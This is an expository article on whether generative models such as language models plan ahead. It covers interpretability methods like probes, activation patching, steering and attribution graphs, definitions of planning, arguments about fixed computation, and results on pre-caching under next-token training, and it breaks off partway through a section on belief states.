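# Anticipation and planning in learned generative models

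## How generative models produce output and how their insides are studied

A generative model is a neural network that produces new material resembling what it learned from, such as sentences, moves in a board game, or frames of a simulated scene. Many of these models build their output one small step at a time. A language model writes a word or part of a word, adds it to its input, and repeats until the text ends. This procedure doesn't require the model to plan ahead. But the second line of a rhymed poem has to end on a particular sound and still make sense, and language models manage this quite often. A model could choose the last word before it starts the line, or it could find a rhyme only when it reaches the end. Both methods can produce the same line, so researchers look at the numbers inside the network while it runs to try to tell which one it used.

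### From a line of verse to the next token

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Later papers used the same couplet.

Before the network processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) lists 128,256 for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and 262,208 for Google's Gemma-3-27B. Llama treats a comma and the line break after it as one token, while Gemma treats them as two. This difference matters when researchers try to identify which token holds a plan.

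The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, 62 of them in Gemma-3-27B. The vector that the network holds at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. In Gemma-3-27B it has 5,376 numbers. Each layer does two things to it, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write roughly as follows, with h(l, t) for the hidden state that enters layer l at position t:

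m(l, t) = h(l, t) + Σ attention( h(l, t); h(l, 1), …, h(l, t) )

h(l+1, t) = m(l, t) + MLP( m(l, t) )

The sum in the first line runs over the layer's attention heads. A head assigns a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, then mixes in information from those positions according to the weights. At the line break, for example, a head might put nearly all its weight on the last word before it and carry over how that word sounds. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. The attention heads and the MLP both add their results to the vector, so whatever an early layer put there stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Interpretability researchers often call this running sum the residual stream.

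After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. One such run from input to output is called a forward pass. Software outside the network then uses the probabilities to pick a token. It either always takes the most likely one, as Lindsey and colleagues did to get the rabbit line, or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the network again.

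Each pass can use more than the tokens already written, because attention at position t draws on the hidden states of all earlier positions, and these can hold much more than a token's identity. When Haiku is about to write "starving", it can draw on whatever the network computed at the line break several tokens earlier. If the hidden state there contains something amounting to "end on rabbit", every pass along the second line can use it, even though the word "rabbit" hasn't been written yet. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found two attention heads in Google's Gemma2 9B that draw on the end of the first line in this way at every token of the second.

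This route is limited because attention in layer 30 reads the hidden states that enter layer 30, so information that only emerges at layer 50 of the line break can't reach the lower layers of later positions. Hidden states also contain nothing that can't be recomputed from the text. Attention never reads from later positions, so adding words to a text doesn't change the hidden states of the words before them. If the hidden states were deleted, rerunning the network on the same text would reproduce them, and software stores them only to save time.

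### Next-token training

A language model gets most of its abilities from next-token training. The training program takes a passage of existing text, runs the network over it, and compares the probabilities at each position with the token that actually follows. The penalty, or loss, depends on how much probability the network gave to the right token:

loss = −Σ log p( token t | tokens 1 to t−1 )

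The program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, to reduce the loss. The loss formula has no term for planning, and a rhyme word counts the same as any other token.

During this training, called teacher forcing, the network always continues from the correct text rather than from its own guesses. Suppose the passage reads "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". A network that favours "a" after "is" incurs a penalty at that token, but it still predicts the next token from text containing the correct "an", as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. In ordinary use nobody corrects the text, so a model that has written "a" must continue from "a". Later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, can narrow this difference by scoring responses that the model wrote itself.

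### Networks that choose moves

Some of the evidence about planning comes from board games, often from studies of policy networks, which take a board position as input and output a probability for each possible move. In the simplest case, one forward pass produces one move, and the network starts afresh from the new board on the next turn. It has no growing text or hidden states from earlier turns to draw on, so any consideration of future moves has to happen between the first and last layers of a single pass. The training target also differs from a language model's, and may be the move that a strong player made or the move that a search program selected. Because these networks also have hidden states, researchers have used the tools described below to look for signs of future moves in chess networks too.

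### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the hidden states of a finished model, without changing the model, to predict some property. Ma and Rui had models complete couplets from 1,000 first lines, stored the hidden state at the line break in each couplet, and trained a probe to predict the last word of the second line. Their linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W and b are a matrix and a vector set by training, and softmax rescales the result into probabilities. They tested it on 200 couplets not used in training.

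If the probe does well on new couplets, information about the rhyme is present at the line break, in a form that simple arithmetic can extract. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) collects reasons to interpret a probe's accuracy with care. Probes extract a fair amount even from networks with random weights. A flexible probe may also memorise its training examples, so Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 to train a second probe on randomised labels and count only the margin between the two. Ma and Rui used ordinary text as their control. The probe's accuracy on this text fell as it predicted further ahead, and at eight tokens it did no better than a guess from token frequencies, so the couplet result wasn't just a result that probes give on any text.

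Even then, the model may not use what the probe finds. The first line already fixes the rhyme, so if an attention head copies the sound of "grab it" to the line break, the probe will succeed even if no later computation uses that information. Belinkov cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered a property that the model didn't need for its task. For rhyme, Ma and Rui found strong probe signals at the line break in models whose rhymes hardly depended on that position.

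### Patching, ablation and steering

To find out whether information matters, a researcher has to change it and see what happens to the output. Activation patching does this by transplanting hidden states. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher chooses two similar prompts, runs the model on the first and saves its internal states, then runs it on the second while overwriting one chosen state with the saved one. Ma and Rui paired the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright" with the same line ending in "fear". When they transplanted the "fear" state to the last word of the "fright" line, one model ended its second line with "appear". The prompt still contained "fright", so the new rhyme had to come from the transplanted state. As a check, they also tried a vector of zeros and a hidden state from an unrelated sentence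 about the weather. Neither produced the target rhyme at more than a negligible rate.

The direction of the transplant determines what a positive result establishes. If a state from a run that shows some behaviour restores the behaviour in a run that lacks it, the state is sufficient, at least with the rest of that second run in place. If transplanting a state in the other direction breaks the behaviour, the state it replaced was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither implies the other. Disrupting one of two components has no effect if either can produce the rhyme. If the rhyme requires both, restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

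Patching also traces only the difference between the two prompts, so it doesn't reveal the effect of anything the "fright" and "fear" lines share, such as the cues that mark the text as verse. The results have been shown only for the prompts tested, which were five pairs in Ma and Rui's main experiment. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that the choice of metric and method can change the conclusion, and gives tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt make the model behave abnormally.

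Ablation is a blunter method, in which the researcher sets a hidden state, or the output of one component, to zero or to its average over many texts and checks what goes wrong in the output. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for these numbers. If zeroing the hidden state at the line break ruins the rhyme, something in that state mattered. But the state presumably carried the fact that a line had just ended as well as any plan for the rhyme, and the experiment can't show which loss ruined the rhyme. A null result is also weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, because some networks have backup heads that take over when another head fails. In a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablated component looked much less important than it was.

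Steering adds a vector to a hidden state and leaves the rest of it in place. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", Maar and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the end of 85 lines of each kind, took the difference, and added it at a single token of a new "sick" line:

h′ = h + 1.5 × ( mean of h over "pain" lines − mean of h over "sick" lines )

If the second line now ends on a word like "rain", the added direction can control the rhyme from several tokens before it appears. The researcher can also check whether the words in between have changed to suit the rhyme. It is harder to tell whether the same mechanism controls the rhyme without intervention. Maar and colleagues selected the layer and position at which the intervention worked best, and the factor of 1.5 makes the added direction larger than the average difference between the two kinds of line. Such a strong intervention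 might work through a path that normal text rarely uses. Ma and Rui raise the same doubt about their own patches and list it as an open question.

### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

A probe trained to detect rhymes can't show what else a hidden state contains. To find that out without guessing in advance, researchers try to break the state into features, which are directions in the hidden states that each respond to one recognisable concept, such as rabbits or a particular vowel sound. Single neurons are poor units for this because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things.

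One way of finding features is a transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate one of the model's MLP blocks. It is much wider than the block, but only a few of its units are active at any moment. In the version that Dunefsky and colleagues describe, x is the input to the MLP and

z = ReLU( W_enc x + b_enc ),  TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. Training minimises

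‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes poor imitation, the second penalizes large total activation, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the balance. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, which makes it more useful for following a computation from step to step than a sparse autoencoder, a closely related tool that learns to reproduce its own input.

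People label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random transcoder features this way, without knowing which method had produced them, and saw an interpretable pattern in 41. An active "rabbit" feature at the line break is thus decent evidence that the network represents something about rabbits before the word appears. But the feature might be active only because the line mentions a carrot. Hanna and Ameisen observe that the features involved in planning seem to be the ordinary ones for the word in question, so we can't tell from the label alone whether the network is planning to write "rabbit" or merely associating rabbits with carrots. Labels are also coarser than features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and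 found no single "during" feature that was active on all of them.

An attribution graph maps how features influence one another on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues substitute transcoder features for all the MLP neurons, in a variant where a feature can write to every later layer, and keep the attention weights exactly as the original model computed them. Wherever the imitation misses, they add an error term to make up the gap. The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely output tokens. An edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

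A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

i.e. the activation of s times the weight of the connection between them. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so a pruning step drops the weak ones. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and gives up about 20% of the behaviour explained. For the carrot couplet, the graph that Lindsey and colleagues obtained runs from sound features on "it", through "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break, to the final word.

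A graph like this is a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the substitute network, which may reach the same output by other means. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both networks, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suppress or boost the relevant features in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe their published examples as success cases.

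One of the gaps is especially awkward for research on planning. Because the graph takes the attention weights as given, it can show that information travelled from the line break to a later word, but not why the later position drew on the line break. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where that was the interesting part of the computation, and they call their graphs essentially useless for those prompts.

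## What separates prediction, anticipation, planning and search

Suppose a researcher finds something like "rabbit" in the hidden state at the line break, several tokens before the model writes the word. Whether this counts as a plan depends on the definition, and some researchers' definitions require much more than others.

### From prediction to search

Next-token prediction is the least demanding of these four abilities, and every language model has it. A model could write "His hunger was like a starving" one word at a time while its hidden states held no information about how the line would end. Anticipation, the property that probes detect, means that a hidden state holds information about later outputs or events, whether or not the model uses it.

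In forward planning, the model represents a later output, and that representation also causes the output. If deleting the representation of "rabbit" at the line break stops the line from ending on "rabbit", that is evidence of forward planning. In backward planning, the same representation shapes the words leading up to the output. For example, "like a starving" fits before an animal such as "rabbit" but would be odd before "habit". Planning is implicit when both happen in hidden states, and explicit when the model first writes out a plan such as "I should end on rabbit".

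Look-ahead, a term from games, means representing future moves or states and using them to decide the present move. A chess network is looking ahead if it gives up its queen because it represents the checkmate two moves later. Some of those future moves belong to the opponent, so the network has to represent events it won't produce itself. Explicit search goes further, because the system generates several continuations, evaluates and compares them, and keeps a record in a program's memory or in written text.

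These notions don't form a strict hierarchy. A conventional chess program can search without a neural network, so search doesn't imply implicit planning. The older field of automated planning defines planning by the problem to be solved, so any method that reliably solves it counts as planning, whatever the mechanism. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes that problem as finding a sequence of actions that turns an initial state into a goal state under given constraints.

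### Five published definitions

Work on hidden states needs definitions that an experiment can check. Four of the five below come from three papers on rhyme used in the previous section. The fifth comes from *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* by Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), who wanted a test that would work on any text, including computer code.

| Definition | What the hidden state must hold | What must follow from it |
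|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui: planning-compatible representation | The later word, in a form that a probe reads much better here than at other positions | Nothing |
| Ma and Rui: causally active planning site | Information that sets the rhyme | Swapping in the state from a run with a different rhyme moves the ending to that rhyme |
| Maar and colleagues: successful planning | Properties of a later word | The later word, and words in between that make it more likely |
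| Hanna and Ameisen: latent planning | A specific later token or concept | That token or concept, and a preceding context that "licenses" it |
| Nainani and colleagues: planning | A feature whose direction ranks the later token among its top few | Subtracting the feature changes the next token and at least one token in between, and the later token disappears |

Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating a representation that encodes something about a later word, and they require causation only for the planning to be successful. Hanna and Ameisen require causation for any forward planning, because they think a looser definition would apply the term too broadly. The looser definition has the advantage of allowing for plans that fail. For example, a model might represent "rabbit", write half a line leading towards it, and then end the line with a different word.

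They also differ on how specific a plan has to be. If a model represents a rhyming sound but not yet a particular word, it already encodes a property of the later word. The sound is less of a choice than it seems, though, because the first line determines it.

Ma and Rui's stronger notion sets no condition on the intermediate words. If a model carries the rhyme to the line break and picks a rhyming word only at the last moment, the line break still counts as a causally active planning site. Ma and Rui wanted to know where in the network the rhyme information sits when it has its effect, and their definition addresses that question.

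The test that Nainani and colleagues use examines the intermediate words but doesn't check whether they lead to the later one. In one of their examples, Google's Gemma-2-2B writes a Python command that sorts pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. When they suppressed an early feature associated with "1", the model closed the bracket where it would have written a comma, and "1" never appeared. This result passes the test. But almost any change to the next token can change the text that follows, and a later token may then disappear as a side effect. The test's result therefore depends heavily on the feature really being about "1", which they list as a working assumption. Requiring that the context license the later word avoids this problem, though Hanna and Ameisen concede that licensing is hard to quantify.

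Some recent work still uses the weakest standard. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measures the strength of planning by how much of the variance in future tokens can be predicted from hidden states. Under the other definitions, this counts as anticipation, not planning.

### Hard cases

Hanna and Ameisen mention a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could read many later tokens from its hidden states, although there is nothing to plan. Ma and Rui's weaker notion probably excludes this case, because it requires one position to stand out and here all positions are about equally informative. Measures of predictable variance don't exclude it. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps*, the measured strength of planning rises as the context fills, approaching its maximum for one of the two models, but a model that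 was merely settling into a pattern would show the same rise.

Causal tests can also fail to distinguish backward planning from continuing a sequence of even numbers. Suppose an early hidden state holds the rule "add two", and later positions use it. Replacing it with "add three" would change every later number, just as replacing a rhyme changes the end of a line. But the model isn't planning backward, since it doesn't write 4 because 6 is coming. Backward planning requires the model to produce the intermediate tokens because of the later one. It isn't enough that they make the later one more likely, as 4 does for 6.

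The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows how a model can meet one of the two causal conditions without the other. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has processed "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning. They don't count it as latent planning, because the model would presumably write "is" whatever the capital was, so the backward condition fails. Ma and Rui's patching criterion would count it if extended from rhymes to this case. Nainani and colleagues call a feature improvisation if it matters only just before the later token, and planning if it also changes the tokens on the way, so the early "Austin" fits neither description.

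A model that chooses "an" because "accountant" will follow meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, though it plans only one word past the next. They use a second task to address the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word and has merely started to write it. In "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number, and "is 1" is unlikely to be stored as one word. Taken literally, the definition from Nainani and colleagues excludes such cases, because it requires a change in some token between the next one and the planned one, and here there is no token between them.

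A memorised chess opening is harder to classify. A language model that has seen thousands of games in the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, can write the opening's first five moves without evaluating any of them. It might still hold a representation of "Ruy Lopez" from the first move. If changing that representation to "King's Gambit" altered White's second move and everything after it, the model would arguably meet the causal definitions of forward and backward planning, because they require a goal to shape the steps but don't specify where the goal or steps came from.

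*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) divides a planning task into two parts. The first is having the relevant knowledge, which consists of the available actions, what each requires, what it changes, and past plans. The second is assembling that knowledge into a plan that works when its parts interfere with one another. A model that has already seen a closely matching case can skip the assembly, so a chess opening played from memory would not count as planning. One can test for this by changing the problem so that the stored answer is wrong, e.g. by moving one pawn so that the book move loses a piece.

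A similar problem arises when a model recites a memorised poem. The poet may have chosen the last word first and built the line around it, while the model only has to predict the next word. An analysis of the text would find all the signs of planning, but the planning would be the poet's. Hanna and Ameisen guarded against this by having a language model write the first lines for their couplet experiment. An intervention can also help. If deleting the model's representation of the last word leaves the rest of the line unchanged, the model didn't plan the line around that word. The same caution applies to amortised planning, where training teaches a network to output in one pass the choice that a search would have reached. The search may have happened only in the program that supplied the training examples.

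### The argument from fixed computation

Some researchers argue that no experiment of this kind could reveal real planning, because a language model isn't the sort of system that can plan. Assembled from several sources, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each token.
2. It carries nothing from one token to the next except the text.
3. Planning problems differ in how much computation they need, and there is no upper limit.
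4. A system that plans must therefore be able to spend more computation on harder problems.
5. Next-token training gives the model a large store of approximate knowledge, which can produce plan-like text without any planning.

Some researchers conclude that a language model can't plan and that its apparent plans come from memory. Their core argument, as Kambhampati and colleagues put it, is that a system with constant time per token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made the same point in a 2024 interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. He contrasted language models with people, who spend longer on harder questions.

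Both sides can accept the first premise for a single forward pass. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, but the number of layers stays the same, so the number of steps that can depend on one another does too. They disagree about whole answers. LeCun himself noted that total computation grows with the number of tokens produced, and models now vary this number. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) cites several studies in which models trained to reason in writing spent more tokens on harder questions. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), the number of reasoning tokens grew linearly with the complexity of the plan. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes a system that keeps the computation per step nearly constant over long plans by writing its current state into the text at each step.

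Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply. They say in a footnote that prompting or training a model to write out steps changes the original prompt or training. That was a fair point about models that needed a person to tell them to reason step by step, but it is weaker for models that do so by default, unless one insists that the written steps aren't part of the system.

The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* also states the second premise, saying that any strategies inside the model appear during the computation of one token and are then cleared. But later tokens can draw on the hidden states of earlier ones, and recomputing those states from the text would produce the same "rabbit" at the same line break. A plan can therefore persist in practice even if nothing stores it permanently.

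Premises three and four show only that there is a limit to how much a single pass can work out, which is a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from them. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of asking whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. This problem is semi-decidable, meaning that a procedure can eventually confirm every "yes" but will run forever on some "no" cases. No system with a fixed budget can answer all such questions. Neither can a person with an hour to spare, yet we don't usually conclude that people can't plan. Maar and colleagues reply in roughly this way, arguing that people's general planning abilities are limited, yet they plan ahead when they speak, and that a rhyme is simple enough for limited planning to handle. Choosing between "rabbit" and "habit" is presumably well within the limit of a single pass.

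The fifth premise is mostly an empirical claim. Kambhampati and colleagues tested models on Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, and on a version that disguised the names of the actions and objects. Without worked examples, Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 problems in the first version and none in the second. GPT-4 solved 210 in the first and 1 in the second. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, so this is strong evidence that those models relied heavily on familiar wording. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because *Analysis of Optimality* reports that Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 Pro succeed on its planning tasks, often by writing out their reasoning.

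There is also a mathematical reply to the idea that next-token prediction is the wrong kind of process. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, set it out before explaining its limits. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any sequence r is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(r₁, r₂, …, r_L) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(r_L | r₁, …, r_(L−1))

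For any distribution of texts, including texts that people planned, there is a next-token predictor that could reproduce it, given enough memory and computation. Whether training will find that predictor is a separate question about the training objective.

People often conflate LeCun's fixed-computation argument with his argument about compounding errors. If each token has a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that a response of L tokens is entirely right is (1 − ε)^L. With ε at 1%, this falls to about a half after 70 tokens and 13% after 200. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists the assumptions: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one. LeCun himself called independence a very strong assumption. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that even if all three held, the result would be about carrying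 out a plan. A model could have a good plan and still make errors while executing it, and a program that checked for errors and backtracked might save the plan.

### Whether planning requires comparing alternatives

LeCun treats comparing options as central to planning. In the interview he said that a strong chess player can beat a weak one by recognising patterns, but has to think through various options against an equal. He counts only the second kind of play as planning. In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he describes a planner as a system that imagines what a sequence of actions would lead to and measures how well the result satisfies the objective. This view is attractive because it explains why planning is useful, since a system that follows its first idea can't discover that the second was better. It also excludes memorised openings, because they involve no comparison.

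A puzzle from Bachmann and Nagarajan suggests that planning doesn't require comparing alternatives. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the task is to write down the one that ends at a given goal. A system could examine every path and choose the right one, or it could start at the goal and trace the path back, which is easy because only one edge leads into each point along the way. A system that traced the path back internally and then wrote it in forward order would have chosen its first step because of where it led, without considering any alternatives. It seems hard to deny that this is planning. The definitions from Hanna and Ameisen and from Maar and colleagues don't require comparison either.

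Lindsey and colleagues found representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet, and Nainani and colleagues describe this as planning ahead for two possible words. Finding two active candidates is not enough to show that the model compares them. A model's output probabilities always include a runner-up, and a second candidate in a hidden state could be just such a runner-up. To show a comparison, an experiment would have to find that the model represents how the line would turn out with each word, and that these representations determine which word the model writes.

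The abilities may come apart in practice as well. Huang and colleagues gave eleven open models of up to 27 billion parameters a set of 1,040 planning questions, with and without written reasoning, and asked what pattern of abilities would best explain the scores. Their preferred statistical model has two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and gives each question a difficulty on both, b₁ and b₂:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

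Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A version that allowed such compensation fitted hardly better than one with a single ability. The first ability covers whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second covers which states are reachable and which landmarks every successful plan must pass through. Larger models and models that reasoned in writing did better on the first, but the second barely changed. These are patterns in test scores, so they don't show that the networks contain separate mechanisms, and much larger models might behave differently. Still, answering questions about what every possible plan must include is close to what LeCun means by considering options, which differs from following one line of action forward.

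The simplest convention is to use "search" only for comparing alternatives, and "planning" for cases where a represented goal shapes the steps towards it. The path puzzle is then planning without search. A memorised opening can also be planning, in a weak sense, if a stored goal drives the moves. This makes a positive result in the rhyme experiments less impressive than the word "planning" suggests, since a model could produce it by retrieving a familiar phrase that ends on the right sound.

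## Why next-token training produces some preparation for later text, and where it fails to

The training loss has no term for planning, but the right prediction for the next word can depend on words further on. Take the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", and suppose that it continues with "an accountant" 60% of the time, "an auditor" 10% of the time and "a bookkeeper" 30% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) The probability of each article then follows from the probabilities of the nouns:

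P("an") = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7,  P("a") = 0.3

A model could assign "an" a probability of 0.7 without representing any noun, if its training data contained enough similar sentences to show how often "an" comes next. That works less well for sentences unlike any in the data, where a model does better if it estimates how likely each profession is and adds up the probabilities of those that begin with a vowel sound. So estimating the token after next can help a model even if it is trained only to predict the next one.

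Once the hidden state at "is" contains something like "probably accountant", the same information is available one step later, when the model has to produce the noun. This preparation requires no extra computation, because the model already uses the information to predict the token after "is". Training can also produce preparation that has no immediate use, as a little calculus shows.

### How the loss at one token trains earlier positions

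Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, start by pretending that a model has a separate copy of its weights for each position in the text: θ₁ for the first token, θ₂ for the second, and so on. The loss at position 3 depends on all three copies, because attention at position 3 draws on hidden states that θ₁ and θ₂ helped to produce. For a text with three predictions, the total loss is

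ℓ = ℓ₁(θ₁) + ℓ₂(θ₁, θ₂) + ℓ₃(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃)

The gradient, which gives the direction in which training adjusts the weights, has three parts for θ₁:

∇_θ₁ ℓ = ∇_θ₁ ℓ₁ + ∇_θ₁ ℓ₂ + ∇_θ₁ ℓ₃

The ℓ₁ part improves the prediction at position 1. The ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ parts improve the predictions at positions 2 and 3, by changing what the hidden state at position 1 contains for later positions to use. A real model has the same weights at every position, so training adds up the gradients for all the copies:

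∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_θᵢ ℓⱼ

Every term with j greater than i rewards computation at position i for helping prediction at a later position j. A text of 64 tokens has 2,016 such terms and only 64 with j equal to i, though many of the 2,016 may be tiny.

A loss that scores only next-token predictions can therefore train a model to prepare for later predictions. Wu and colleagues call it pre-caching when a model computes something at one position that is useless there but helps later. They call the alternative breadcrumbs, where the features that best serve the present prediction happen to be the ones that later positions need too. The "accountant" example is a case of breadcrumbs.

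A probe can't distinguish pre-caching from a feature that helps predict the next token and is also useful later, because in both cases it finds information about later tokens in an earlier hidden state. The "rabbit" feature at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet could be either. The next token there is "His", and it isn't obvious how much the feature helps the model predict it. If it doesn't help at all, the feature is pre-cached. If rabbits make a line about hunger more likely, and such a line tends to start with "His", the model might have learned the feature because it helps predict "His".

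### Training without the signal from later tokens

To measure how much pre-caching matters, Wu and colleagues remove the gradient terms with j greater than i, which they call myopic training. The software still passes earlier hidden states to later positions, but it blocks the gradient from flowing back through them. Later positions can use whatever they find, while nothing trains the earlier positions to leave anything useful behind. The weights θ̃ that this procedure aims for satisfy

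θ̃ = the θ that minimises Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

Wu and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, myopic training finds the weights that make the best possible predictions at the present position when the past hidden states are held fixed. One condition is that the loss is strongly convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. The losses of real networks aren't, so the proof gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it will reach these weights.

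The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one. A large gap means that pre-caching lowers the loss on the task, and a gap near zero means that breadcrumbs are enough.

Wu and colleagues first tried a made-up task that all but requires pre-caching. At each position n the model receives a random number xₙ and the result of a biased coin toss zₙ, which is 1 with probability p. It has to output

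yₙ = xₙ if zₙ = 0,  and  yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if zₙ = 1

The value sin(10xₙ) may be part of the next ten answers, but it is never part of the current one. A two-layer transformer can do the task easily if the first layer computes this value at every position and the second layer adds up ten of them. If the first layer doesn't compute the sines, the second layer has to collect ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines itself, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

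| p | Loss, myopic training | Loss, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |

These losses are divided by p to make the rows comparable. At p = 1, the myopic model did no better than one that always outputs zero, which also scores 1.26. At p = 0.01, the chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, yet the ordinary model still learned to prepare it. Linear probes confirmed that the sine was present after the first layer at its own position. The probes couldn't have computed it from xₙ, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship.

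So ordinary training can produce pre-caching. Whether it does so on real text is a separate matter, and for small models the answer seems to be "not much". Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

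Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05 (5.33 − 3.28), and the myopic model achieves 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%. The remaining gap of 0.12 means that the ordinary model gives the right token about 13% more probability on a typical prediction. That difference is real, but GPT-2 would get most of the benefit of its earlier hidden states even if training had never rewarded it for making them useful to later predictions.

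On a sample of books, the myopic model had lower loss than the ordinary model at the start of each passage, but soon had higher loss. This fits the theory, because a myopic model can spend all its computation on the current token, which helps until there is enough earlier text for the missing preparation to matter.

They also estimated how much pre-caching reduces the ordinary model's accuracy on present tokens. They trained a new network that received its past hidden states from the finished ordinary model, so its training could be devoted entirely to present tokens. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for the future reduces the ordinary model's present accuracy very little.

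Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. Training the larger models from scratch would have taken too much data, so the researchers trained the published models further, with or without the later gradients. The models trained without those gradients may have kept some pre-caching from their original training, which would make the gap look too small. The larger models may also have had more to unlearn and not recovered by the end, which would make it look too large. So I'd guess the direction of the trend is more reliable than its steepness. All the passages were 64 tokens long, so the comparison doesn't measure preparation over paragraphs or pages.

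Pre-caching is weaker than planning. In the sine task, the network computes a number that it may use later, but this doesn't commit it to a particular output. The gradient argument shows that next-token training can reward early computation for its later effects, which is a minimum requirement for planning.

### Belief states

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) models text as the output of a simple machine that has a few internal states and emits a token each time it moves from one state to another. An observer sees only the tokens, so to predict well, the observer has to keep track of which state the machine is probably in. This list of probabilities, one for each state, is called a belief state.

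One example is a machine that repeats a pattern of three tokens: a 0, a 1, and a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Call its states S₀ (about to emit the 0), S₁ (about to emit the 1) and S_R (about to emit the random digit). Someone who knows the pattern but starts watching at an arbitrary moment gives each state a probability of 1/3.

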